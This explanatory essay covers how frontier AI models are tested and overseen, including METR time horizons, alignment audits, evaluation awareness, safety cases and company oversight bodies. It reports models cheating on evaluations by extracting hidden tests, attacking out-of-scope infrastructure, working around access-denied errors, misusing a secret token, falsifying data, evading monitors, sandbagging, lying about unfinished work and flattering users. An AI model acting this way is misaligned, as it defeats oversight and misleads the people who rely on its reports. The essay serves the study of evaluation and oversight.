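Software tests are faster and cheaper, but they have a different problem, which METR ran into when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol. For its best-known measure, the time horizon, METR records how long people with the right expertise take to complete a set of software tasks, then gives the same tasks to a model. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that the human time strongly predicts whether the model will succeed. Models do well on tasks that take a person minutes and worse on those that take days.

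METR summarises this pattern with a logistic curve, which can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p(t) is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β determines how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. With β equal to 1 and a horizon of 12 hours, the model would succeed at 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks. The hours always measure how long a person would take, and the model may need only a few minutes.

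To draw this curve, METR has to mark each attempt as a success or a failure. Sol made that difficult by cheating more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with its usual agent software. On some tasks, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. On another, it extracted concealed source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

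| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

Each way of scoring the cheating attempts has some justification. Counting them as failures is natural because the model hasn't done the task, but this underestimates the model if it may have succeeded honestly without the shortcut. Excluding them avoids guessing, but it left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes credits Sol with work it didn't do.

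METR used a standard rule fixed in advance, which stops a tester from picking the most convenient number afterwards but doesn't make the number right. METR said that none of its three figures, including the 11.3 hours, was a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. It added that the wording of prompts and task instructions can influence how often a model cheats, so even the cheating rate depends partly on the test.

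The best way to score a model that steals a test's answer key depends on the threat. A company worried about automated AI research should care whether the model can do the research, and unsolved problems have no answer key to steal, so it could reasonably count the attempt as a failure. A company worried about cyberattacks should see the same behaviour as a bad sign and could reasonably count it as a success, because attackers also need to find ways into hidden files.

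Even so, METR did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research or that it met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this view on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, both of which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. This inference is reasonable, but relying on the trend would miss a model that broke with it, and tests are most needed for such models.

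### Tests that models have outgrown

METR was dealing with cheating and was also running out of hard tasks. It places a model's ability between the tasks the model can solve and those it can't, so it needs some of both (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR had introduced a larger set of tasks and recalculated the horizons of 14 models in January 2026, only weeks before that model's release.

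METR expanded its tests again in November 2026. The title of the report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) summarises the state of the field: *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks that it estimated would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended work. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse on work that required judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

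These additions let METR measure higher levels of capability, but estimates of how long a task would take are less reliable than measured times, and METR's staff have to grade the evaluation designs because a program can't. The evaluations that the models designed were useless, so companies can't yet rely on models to supply harder tests.

A more damaging objection is that success in a test may not predict success in the real world. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the time horizon is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace large numbers of workers or pose existential risks. He cites METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real ones: a computer can mark every task, no other agents get in the way, resources are rarely scarce and mistakes seldom have consequences. He also objects that METR based its estimates of how long people take on a small, biased sample.

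Data from inside the companies give this objection some support. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks that take people about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after his own adjustments to OpenAI's figures. Others have projected horizons from benchmarks that are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap depends on who is timed, because a specialist can be up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmers METR used to set its task lengths. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

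But real-world performance is also improving quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026 on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. These are a company's estimates about its own products. If they are roughly right, the benchmarks overstate what models can do in practice today, though a year or two of such progress could close much of the gap.

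Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that the graph uses a 50% success threshold and so doesn't measure reliability. This is a reasonable objection for ordinary work, where an assistant that fails half the time is a nuisance. At 80% success, METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview was about 4 hours, compared with at least 16 hours at 50%. The objection is much weaker for dangerous capabilities, because a criminal may need to succeed only once. Someone with a 50% chance on each of four independent attempts has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. How much this matters depends on the consequences of failure. A failed intrusion attempt may have none or may alert the defenders, while a failed cell culture sets the work back by days.

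Tests can also miss a danger because it falls outside the task, as the Hugging Face breach did.

### Precaution without proof

A high score in a test doesn't establish that a model would do serious harm in the world. The usual reply is that a company doesn't need to establish this before taking precautions.

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's framework rates a model High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe harm. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but treated it as High and switched on the safeguards that go with the rating. It did the same with the reasoning version of GPT-5 in August. Anthropic had reasoned in much the same way about Opus 4 in May. Once models passed tests that they used to fail, neither company could show that the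 danger was absent.

The reasoning is sound but incomplete. Let p be the probability that the model gives real help with a catastrophe, L the loss if the catastrophe happens, r the share of that loss which safeguards would prevent, and C the cost of the safeguards. The safeguards are worthwhile if p × r × L is greater than C. If p is 5%, L is 1,000 and r is one half, they are worthwhile at any cost below 25, even though the model is probably harmless.

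The trial by Hong and colleagues is a useful check on these decisions because it tested models from the same period. It found no large effect on whether novices finished, so in hindsight the companies may have been more careful than necessary with those models. But the trial's interval for a typical task extends to 2.62, and the companies didn't have the result in the summer of 2025. Blocking some questions about virology was a modest restriction, and it was worth it to avoid guessing how much the models would help novices.

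Precautions cost a company much more at the higher thresholds. At the lower biological threshold, it adds filters that inconvenience some legitimate biologists, and it still sells the model. Once Anthropic had built those safeguards for Opus 4, it lost little by conceding that later models had reached the same level. A higher threshold can require a halt, or restrictions that eliminate a large part of a company's sales, which gives the company a strong incentive to conclude that the model falls short. Companies sometimes accept such limits, as OpenAI did when it restricted internal work with Astra. But evidence is easier to get in cybersecurity than in biology, because a tester can watch a model break out of a browser.

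The loss of hard tests does the most damage when a company needs to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A company that can't rule out a danger may act as though it were present, and even a poor test is enough to justify that. But to say that Opus 5.5 has not reached CB-2, Anthropic needs evidence that the model can't do something. That evidence has to come from tasks the model still fails after serious elicitation, or from experts who have looked for the ability and not found it. If every new model passes the old tests, the finding depends increasingly on the experts.

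## Tests of whether a model behaves as intended

A propensity test measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice. Knowing what the model is capable of is not enough to predict this. An agent that could break into a hospital's network may never try unless someone asks, while a weaker agent may delete the hospital's backups to free up disk space. An alignment audit searches more broadly for aims or habits the developer didn't intend.

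Propensity is harder to test than capability. A single success shows that a model has an ability, as when Astra broke out of a browser, but a single instance of good behaviour is weak evidence of a tendency, because the model may act differently with another user, on a longer task or after its tenth failed attempt. Capability testers also know what to look for, whereas auditors may be looking for a habit that nobody has thought of. The company mostly wants to know how the model behaves outside tests, and Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results mean much beyond the settings in which testers obtained them.

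### Where the evidence comes from

In a staged scenario, testers give the model an opportunity to misbehave and count how often the model takes it. One scenario in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) was prompted by the Hugging Face breach. The model must extract a hidden piece of text from a target in a very hard hacking exercise. OpenAI planted a second copy in nearby infrastructure that was easier to attack but outside the assignment. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden infrastructure in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. But when Astra met warnings such as an "access denied" error in simulated office work, it looked for a way around them in 19% of runs (Sol did so in 64%). A company's opinion of Astra would therefore depend heavily on which of these scenarios it ran.

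Records of real use don't have this problem, because users supply the situations, but a company has no records until it puts the model to work. OpenAI tried to get around this with the simulation of internal coding tasks mentioned earlier. It took past tasks, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had Astra produce a new last turn while another model imitated the tools' responses. A monitor then graded each result for severity. Serious flags, for actions to which a reasonable user would strongly object, were rare for both models, with 34 for Astra (0.063% of tasks) and 73 for Sol (0.135%). In one case, which a scenario writer might never have thought of, a user had asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice, and Astra took a secret token from a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages as that service. The simulation replays only the last turn,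 however, so it can miss trouble that Astra would have caused earlier in the task.

Testers also read the model's chain of thought, which can reveal a motive that its actions don't. If a model does badly on a piece of safety research, for example, its actions alone may not show whether it tried and failed or held back on purpose. Anthropic considered Claude Opus 4.8's written reasoning a good reflection of what the model did next. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objected that reading the chain of thought misses any reasoning the model doesn't write down. It argued that some of Anthropic's verdicts were more confident than its methods justified, but didn't claim that Opus 4.8 was unsafe.

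That leaves the model's internal workings. A common tool is the linear probe, which looks for a pattern in the numbers a model computes as it reads. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built one from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair suggested that the model was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an evaluator. If a(x) is the list of numbers at one layer of the model after it has read prompt x, the probe is the average difference

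v = (1/16) × Σ [a(user prompt) − a(evaluator prompt)]

The researchers scaled v to length 1 and scored each new prompt by the product a(x) · v. A high score means the model's internal state resembles its state when talking to a user, and a low score means it resembles its state in a test. In June 2026, Anthropic used interpretability on Claude Mythos 5 and concluded that the model was aware that its reckless actions were transgressive as it carried them out. Observing the actions or reading a polite explanation afterwards would not have established this. But a probe finds only the pattern its builders trained it to find, and that pattern may partly reflect something else, such as the style of the prompts.

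### The blind auditing experiment

Auditors rarely learn whether they missed something, because nobody knows what hidden aims a real model has, if any. Marks and colleagues (2025) therefore gave a model a hidden aim and asked other people to find it (*Auditing language models for hidden objectives*).

The aim concerned reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The researchers trained their model on invented documents about errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, whatever the dish. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors and not to admit doing so. The model went on to exploit other errors described in the documents, although it had never been rewarded for exploiting them. It had apparently acquired a general aim of doing whatever it expected reward models to score highly.

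Four teams had three days to investigate the model, without knowing its aim or how the researchers had trained it. Three of the teams could examine the model's weights and search its training data, and all three found the aim using a mixture of interpretability, unusual prompts and analysis of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its answers, and it did not find the aim.

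This experiment is the best-known evidence that auditors need deep access. Its result is plausible, but the evidence is thin. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, there was still a one-in-four chance that it would be the least-informed team. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of access to the weights from that of access to the training data. The data were probably unusually helpful because they contained documents describing the errors the model exploited, and a real developer is unlikely to have documents that explain its model's secret aim.

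Marks and colleagues also tried eight auditing techniques with people who already knew the answer. In one, the auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can reveal information it has learned to withhold in its replies. The technique doesn't require access to the weights, but it needs more control over the input than an ordinary chat window gives. A company could offer an auditor many levels of access between a chat window and full access.

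### Automated audits

Three days of work by several experts is a lot for one model, now that companies release models every few weeks. Since 2025, researchers have used other models for much of the work. In Petri, an auditor model invents situations, plays the user, simulates the tools and holds long conversations with the model under test. Bloom tests one chosen behaviour in more depth. *ANCHOR* (2026) extends the approach to agents that carry out tasks on a computer, with the auditor playing a malicious user.

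*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic check on such auditors. The researchers gave each copy of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, one of 14 hidden habits, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They planted each habit through either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the model not to confess, which made 56 models. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each run with ten guesses about the habit, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

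| Tools, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations held by Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal state towards honesty | 22.3% |
| A helper model that writes many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

This appears to contradict the blind experiment, because tools that look inside the model did worse than the best tools that only prompt it. Tools that look inside the model helped a little with models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. The investigator often used a tool too little, couldn't tell a clue from noise, or had a clue and drew no conclusion from it. A team of human experts might have done better with the same tools. The investigator also had no access to training data. One explanation that fits both studies,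 though nobody has tested it directly, is that the data helped the successful human teams more than the weights did.

Habits planted through documents were the easiest to find, with success rates of up to 86.6% for the best tool. Marks and colleagues had also used documents, which suggests their model was one of the easier targets. A success rate of 58% with ten guesses also overstates the auditor's ability, because the auditor started with the information that there was something to find. In a real audit there may be nothing, and an auditor that always produces ten suspicions would keep safety staff busy with false alarms.

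### Two companies test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own alignment tests on the other's public models. Each company turned off some of its external filters for the other's tests, and both published their results on the same day in August.

Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) reported Anthropic's half of the exercise in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. An automated auditor used 250 written scenario ideas to start about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 longer ones. A Claude model scored the conversations, usually without being told which model it was scoring. OpenAI's o3 did as well as or better than Anthropic's models on most measures. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with clearly harmful requests more readily than the testers expected, often when simply asked. Every model except o3 was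 sycophantic to some degree, and some eventually encouraged simulated users who had delusions. Anthropic found no model from either company to be egregiously misaligned.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and found them very good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but somewhat worse than OpenAI's reasoning models at resisting jailbreaks. On factual questions without a search tool, they refused to answer up to 70% of the time, so they made few false statements but were less useful. OpenAI also ran 13 staged scenarios 100 times each to see whether a model would break a promise or lie about unfinished work. o3 and Sonnet 4 did so least often. When o3 planned to lie, it usually stated this plainly in its reasoning, while Opus 4 often deceived without using such explicit language.

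Neither company wanted readers to rank the models by these results, and there were good reasons not to. Anthropic's software suited Claude, while GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of conversations. OpenAI had developed most of its scenarios by looking for weaknesses in its own smaller models. Anthropic couldn't use tests that required reading the private reasoning of OpenAI's models, whereas OpenAI could read Claude's.

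The exercise probably taught the companies more about their tests than about their models. OpenAI said Anthropic's findings generally matched its own research priorities, and it welcomed scenarios it hadn't concentrated on, such as whistleblowing. OpenAI had also released GPT-5 by the time the results came out, so they covered models it was already replacing. Bowman and colleagues expected such exchanges to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because they take so much work to organise, and thought publishing the test materials would reach more people. Publication would let any outsider repeat the tests, but it would also make the scenarios more likely to end up in later models' training data.

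### Evaluation awareness

Staged tests depend on the model behaving as it would in real work. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can change its behavior. Researchers measure it in three ways, which give very different results.

Researchers can check whether models recognise tests by asking them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. It scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three closed-source families the newest model did best. The exact scores depend on the collection, because all the models rated real conversations with Claude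 as more natural than real conversations with other systems. The method also measures only whether a model can recognise a test when asked, and a model that can may not consider the question unprompted.

Testers can instead count how often a model mentions the possibility in its reasoning, or look for signs of it inside the model. The published figures for 2026 include the following:

| Model | Setting | Sign of awareness | Rate |
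|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated coding tasks at OpenAI | Written reasoning | 2.8% of tasks |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same tasks | Written reasoning | 9.6% of tasks |
| GPT-5.5 | Staged scenarios about deception and sabotage, very high reasoning effort | Written reasoning | 27.7% of runs |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same scenarios and effort | Written reasoning | 41.1% of runs |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same scenarios, maximum effort | Written reasoning | 50.6% of runs |
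| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's main behavioural tests | Internal activity | About 29% of conversations |

The figures for OpenAI's models come from the Astra system card, and those for the staged scenarios come from Apollo Research, an outside tester that had three days with the model. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence either way, because the model showed so much awareness of being tested and Apollo had so little time. Heidari and colleagues describe an earlier case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess the alignment of an Anthropic model because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

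The figure for Mythos Preview comes from *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the model's system card. Anthropic also broke its results down by conversation turn. In 6.5% of turns, there were internal signs of awareness but no sign of it in the text, while the model mentioned a test in only 1.1%. Counting mentions therefore gives a lower bound on awareness, perhaps far below the true rate. Heidari and colleagues found a similar gap in six open-weight models. Their probe could distinguish tests from real conversations in all six, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer, but at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no hint of awareness. The probe also barely predicted which answers would contain such a hint.

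Models' awareness that they are being tested seems to be growing. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, put this awareness into words significantly more often than earlier models did. In the card for Mythos 5 the same month, Anthropic reported significant rates of awareness that was "not always verbalized".

### Whether good behaviour in tests still counts

If a model recognises every test, a company can't tell from the results whether the model behaves well everywhere or only when tested. According to NPR, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where models believe nobody is watching. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, described the resulting task to Axios as working out how a model that knows it is being watched would behave in real-world use.

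A test becomes less informative as the model recognises more of its runs as tests. Suppose a bad model would cheat in 5% of the runs it takes to be real and in none that it recognises as tests. If it recognises none of them, the chance that it completes 300 runs without cheating is 0.95^300, or about one in five million. If it recognises 90%, its rate of cheating falls to 0.5%, and the chance that it never cheats rises to 22%. If it recognises all of them, it will never cheat in the test, so the result can't distinguish it from a good model. On these assumptions, a test remains useful until the model recognises nearly all the runs, and the measurements above don't suggest that models do. But the assumptions make tests look more useful than they may be, because the scenarios with the most dramatic opportunities for wrongdoing may also be the easiest to recognise.

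Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In simulated hacking exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra sometimes attacked outside software projects. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that the targets are fake, the tests are much weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. The institute was still investigating this when OpenAI published the findings.

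One response is to make tests more realistic. For its simulation of coding tasks, OpenAI had a model compare each simulated record with the original and pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from a perfect imitation. Astra still mentioned being tested much more often than the models in the original records had (9.6% against 0.76%). When OpenAI left out every task on which either model had mentioned a test, Astra's advantage over Sol remained about the same. This is decent evidence that the advantage didn't come from awareness the models expressed, but they could have recognized tests without mentioning it. The critique *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that Astra may do more of its thinking silently, because it solves harder problems than Sol with far less written reasoning. This is a conjecture, but it can't be refuted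 from the written record.

Internal measurements address unspoken awareness more directly. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's internal representations of being tested and found that some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly. So awareness had improved the model's conduct in tests, though apparently not by much. This is the most useful of the replies because it estimates the size of the effect. But the estimate relies on Anthropic having found the right representations and changed nothing else. When Heidari and colleagues altered their models' internal states too strongly, some of the models produced empty or degenerate answers.

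The third reply is to monitor models in real use, where there is no test to recognise. Bowman and colleagues were somewhat reassured that the models in the 2025 exercise had already been in public use for a while without major surprises. But the records that Li and colleagues collected include cases in which agents in real use deleted data or acted without authorisation. Monitoring also has limits, since a model may suspect that someone is monitoring it. OpenAI uses the broader term "metagaming" for reasoning about oversight or feedback from outside the task, and warns that such reasoning may not stay visible in the chain of thought. METR has proposed that developers let it analyse their internal incidents, including whether training may have suppressed evidence of worse misalignment. If a company trains a model against every fault it sees, a drop in incidents could mean that the faults are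 gone or that they are harder to detect.

These replies justify some confidence in tests, but not full confidence. Mallen thinks there is "pretty strong evidence" that current models don't game their tasks for the sake of long-term goals. That is a narrower claim than that the models behave well, but it concerns the danger that would make evaluation awareness most worrying.

### Failures too rare for a test to find

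A model that never recognises a test can still pass one by luck. Suppose testers run a scenario 300 times and see no failures. If the model's true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^300. The highest rate compatible with it at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

After n test runs without a failure, the upper limit on a model's true failure rate is about 3/n. After 300 such runs, the true rate may be zero, but it may also be about 1%, which would mean 10,000 failures over a million runs. To be confident that a model fails less than once in a million runs, testers would need about three million runs without a failure.

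Apollo's results for Astra show why the number of runs matters. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, a rate of 0.17%. At that rate, Apollo would have had a 60% chance of seeing no falsification in 300 runs, yet a million runs would produce about 1,700 cases. In another 20,000 runs, the prompt explained the harm that false data would do, and Astra falsified nothing. That result is still compatible with a rate of 0.015%, or 150 cases in a million runs.

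The calculation also assumes that the test runs resemble real use. A model might behave perfectly in ordinary work but fail nearly every time in one unusual situation that the testers left out. Repeating the same scenario wouldn't reveal that failure, so testers vary the situations and concentrate on those where they expect failures. This finds more faults for the same money, but the measured failure rate no longer estimates the rate in real use.

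## Who inside the company decides on the results

When testers can show only that a model fails in at most 1% of runs, someone must decide whether that is good enough for release. That person also hears from colleagues who have promised customers the model by a certain date. Internal oversight means that people in the company or on its board who did not build the model review such decisions and have a stated power over them.

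A body with the power to *advise* gives an opinion that the decision-maker may ignore. One with the power to *delay* can hold up a release until the company, for example, runs another test or strengthens a filter. One with the power to *forbid* can refuse a release, and the people who want it can't overrule that decision. In practice a long delay comes close to a ban, because a model loses much of its value once rivals overtake it.

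It also matters what happens when a body doesn't respond. If a release needs the body's approval, it can't go ahead without a response. Otherwise, it can go ahead even if an overworked committee hasn't had time to review it.

| Body | Power over a release | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | Advises | Chief executive |
| OpenAI: chief executive or a delegate | Decides | Board |
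| OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee of the board | Can delay or halt | Not made public |
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Officer | Approves jointly with the chief executive (2025 policy) | Board |
| Anthropic: Long-Term Benefit Trust | None directly, but it chooses directors | A large majority of shareholders |
| Google DeepMind: internal safety councils | Approve plans and safety cases | Not specified |

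### OpenAI's advisers and its board

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff send the results of dangerous-capability tests to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior employees. If the group finds that a model has reached a threshold, it also considers a report that lists the ways severe harm could come about, the safeguards meant to prevent each one, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence or call for stronger safeguards.

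OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision and may accept a risk that the safety advisory group has warned about. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without consulting them. Under the framework, the group can't "filibuster", so it can't delay a release. OpenAI didn't name the members when it published the framework, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many of them are also responsible for launching products.

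The board's Safety and Security Committee has more power. In 2024, OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). Sam Altman, the chief executive, left the committee, where he would have reviewed his own decisions.

Sources differ on how much power the committee has. The framework lets it review decisions and demand reports, but leaves reversing a decision to the board. In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure as a for-profit company under a nonprofit. Under those agreements, the committee can require safety measures, up to halting a release, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring. Kolter told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety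 panel*, that the committee could "request delays". The difference between requesting and requiring would matter in a dispute, and the coalition wants OpenAI to publish the board resolution that defines the committee's authority.

Kolter testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, without pushback, and that its requests for more information had held up a model on many other occasions. This is the best public evidence that oversight at OpenAI affects releases, although Kolter doesn't say which models the committee delayed or why in the testimony that Not For Private Gain quotes.

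The committee's members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public sign that they have staff of their own. Nearly all the nonprofit's directors also sit on the board of the company they oversee, and two recent appointees to both boards run businesses that are significant OpenAI customers. In September 2026, the nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, added Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano, an alignment researcher who has worked at the US government's centre for testing AI, is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. He gives the committee expertise and some distance from the business, but he can't read every test report himself.

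### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, its policy was that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together decided whether a model had reached a threshold and whether its safeguards were adequate. They had to share their decision and the reports behind it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead.

On paper, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer could refuse a release, which OpenAI's advisory group can't. Jared Kaplan, who took the post in 2024, is a co-founder and the company's chief science officer. He has the standing to contradict the chief executive, but also a large personal interest in the company's success.

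The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in Anthropic. They can choose a majority of its directors, and the company consults them on changes to its safety policy, but they don't vote on releases. If they disliked a release, they could appoint directors who might replace the chief executive, but that would take far longer than the release. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Even a direct power to dismiss a chief executive can be hard to use. OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and had to take him back within days.

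Google DeepMind relies on councils of senior staff. Under its Frontier Safety Framework, testers set an alert threshold below the dangerous level. When a model reaches the alert threshold, the team writes a response plan, which a body such as the AGI Safety Council reviews and approves. If a model reaches the dangerous level, such a body must also accept a safety case before the model becomes generally available. It can therefore in effect block general release, but its members work for Google, and the framework doesn't specify who may overrule them.

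### How a safety case works

A committee that can refuse a release needs an argument to assess, and a safety case provides one. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from industries where failures can kill people, such as aviation and nuclear power. In a safety case, the company has to state a conclusion and show how the evidence supports it, whereas an ordinary test report lists results and leaves the reader to draw a conclusion.

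With a safety case, a company may carry on only once it has made a convincing argument that doing so is safe enough, whereas under a threshold it may usually carry on until a test suggests danger. *Safety cases for frontier AI (2024)* applies the safety case standard to training and fine-tuning as well as release.

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The documentation would cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new and complex behaviour at each level of capability makes aviation's rigour hard to match. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes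 the company had introduced. It also required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal deployment, or from there to customers.

Suppose OpenAI wants to continue training a coding agent that is good at hacking. Using the kinds of safeguard and evidence the company has described, it could build a safety case as follows:

1. Staff state a claim with limits, for example that four more weeks of training on a particular group of computers won't lead the agent to harm anyone outside the company.
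2. They list the ways the claim could turn out false. The agent might attack an outside server, for instance, or a thief might steal a checkpoint.
3. They give an argument against each. For the attack, they might argue that the agent rarely tries such things, that its computers have no internet connection, and that a monitor would alert staff in time.
4. They support each part with evidence. They can set strong models to escape from the isolated computers, and have red teamers play a malicious agent to see how often the monitor catches them.
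5. Someone who didn't write the argument looks for holes in it.
6. Staff specify what would invalidate the case, such as a sharp rise in the agent's hacking scores.
7. A person or committee with the power to stop the run accepts or rejects the case.

OpenAI already does something like the sixth step for releases under its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The framework commits the company to recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

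The hardest part is combining the safeguards. The probability of an undetected attack is

P(attack) × P(escape, given an attack) × P(missed, given an attack and an escape)

If three safeguards each fail 1% of the time, multiplying those rates gives a one-in-a-million chance that all three fail together. But an agent clever enough to escape may also be clever enough to fool the monitor. If it fools the monitor half the time, the chance is one in 20,000, or 50 times as high. A company that measures each safeguard separately and multiplies the results can badly underestimate the risk.

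Astra broke security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol in tests. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra, when instructed to evade monitoring, could underperform in tests without detection and sometimes got past internal monitors during sabotage tasks. The chance that the model would break a restriction had apparently fallen, while the chance that a violation would go undetected may have risen. A system card can report both findings, but whoever writes a safety case has to work out whether the combined risk went up or down.

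A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and missed serious hazards. An AI company that has already booked the chips for its next training run could easily make the same mistake. The fifth and seventh steps protect against it only if the people who carry them out are free to disagree.

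### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered most of ChatGPT. The update did well on standard tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy.

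OpenAI released the update anyway, and finished rolling it out on April 25. Users soon found that ChatGPT praised poor ideas and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. On April 27 OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The following week, the company said it had been wrong to trust the positive results from users over the testers' doubts. It suspected that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signals that limited flattery.

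The account didn't identify who made the decision. The Safety Advisory Group had no obvious role, because the framework covers only harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. The testers could advise, but a vague sense that something was off was unlikely to outweigh favourable numbers.

Although OpenAI couldn't sensibly let every such feeling stop a launch, a power to delay the update for a week while somebody worked out what the testers had noticed would have done little harm. The company announced afterwards that it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was hard to quantify. Withdrawing the update was technically easy, but the harm to people who had taken the model's encouragement seriously is unknown.

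### GPT-6 Astra and its successor

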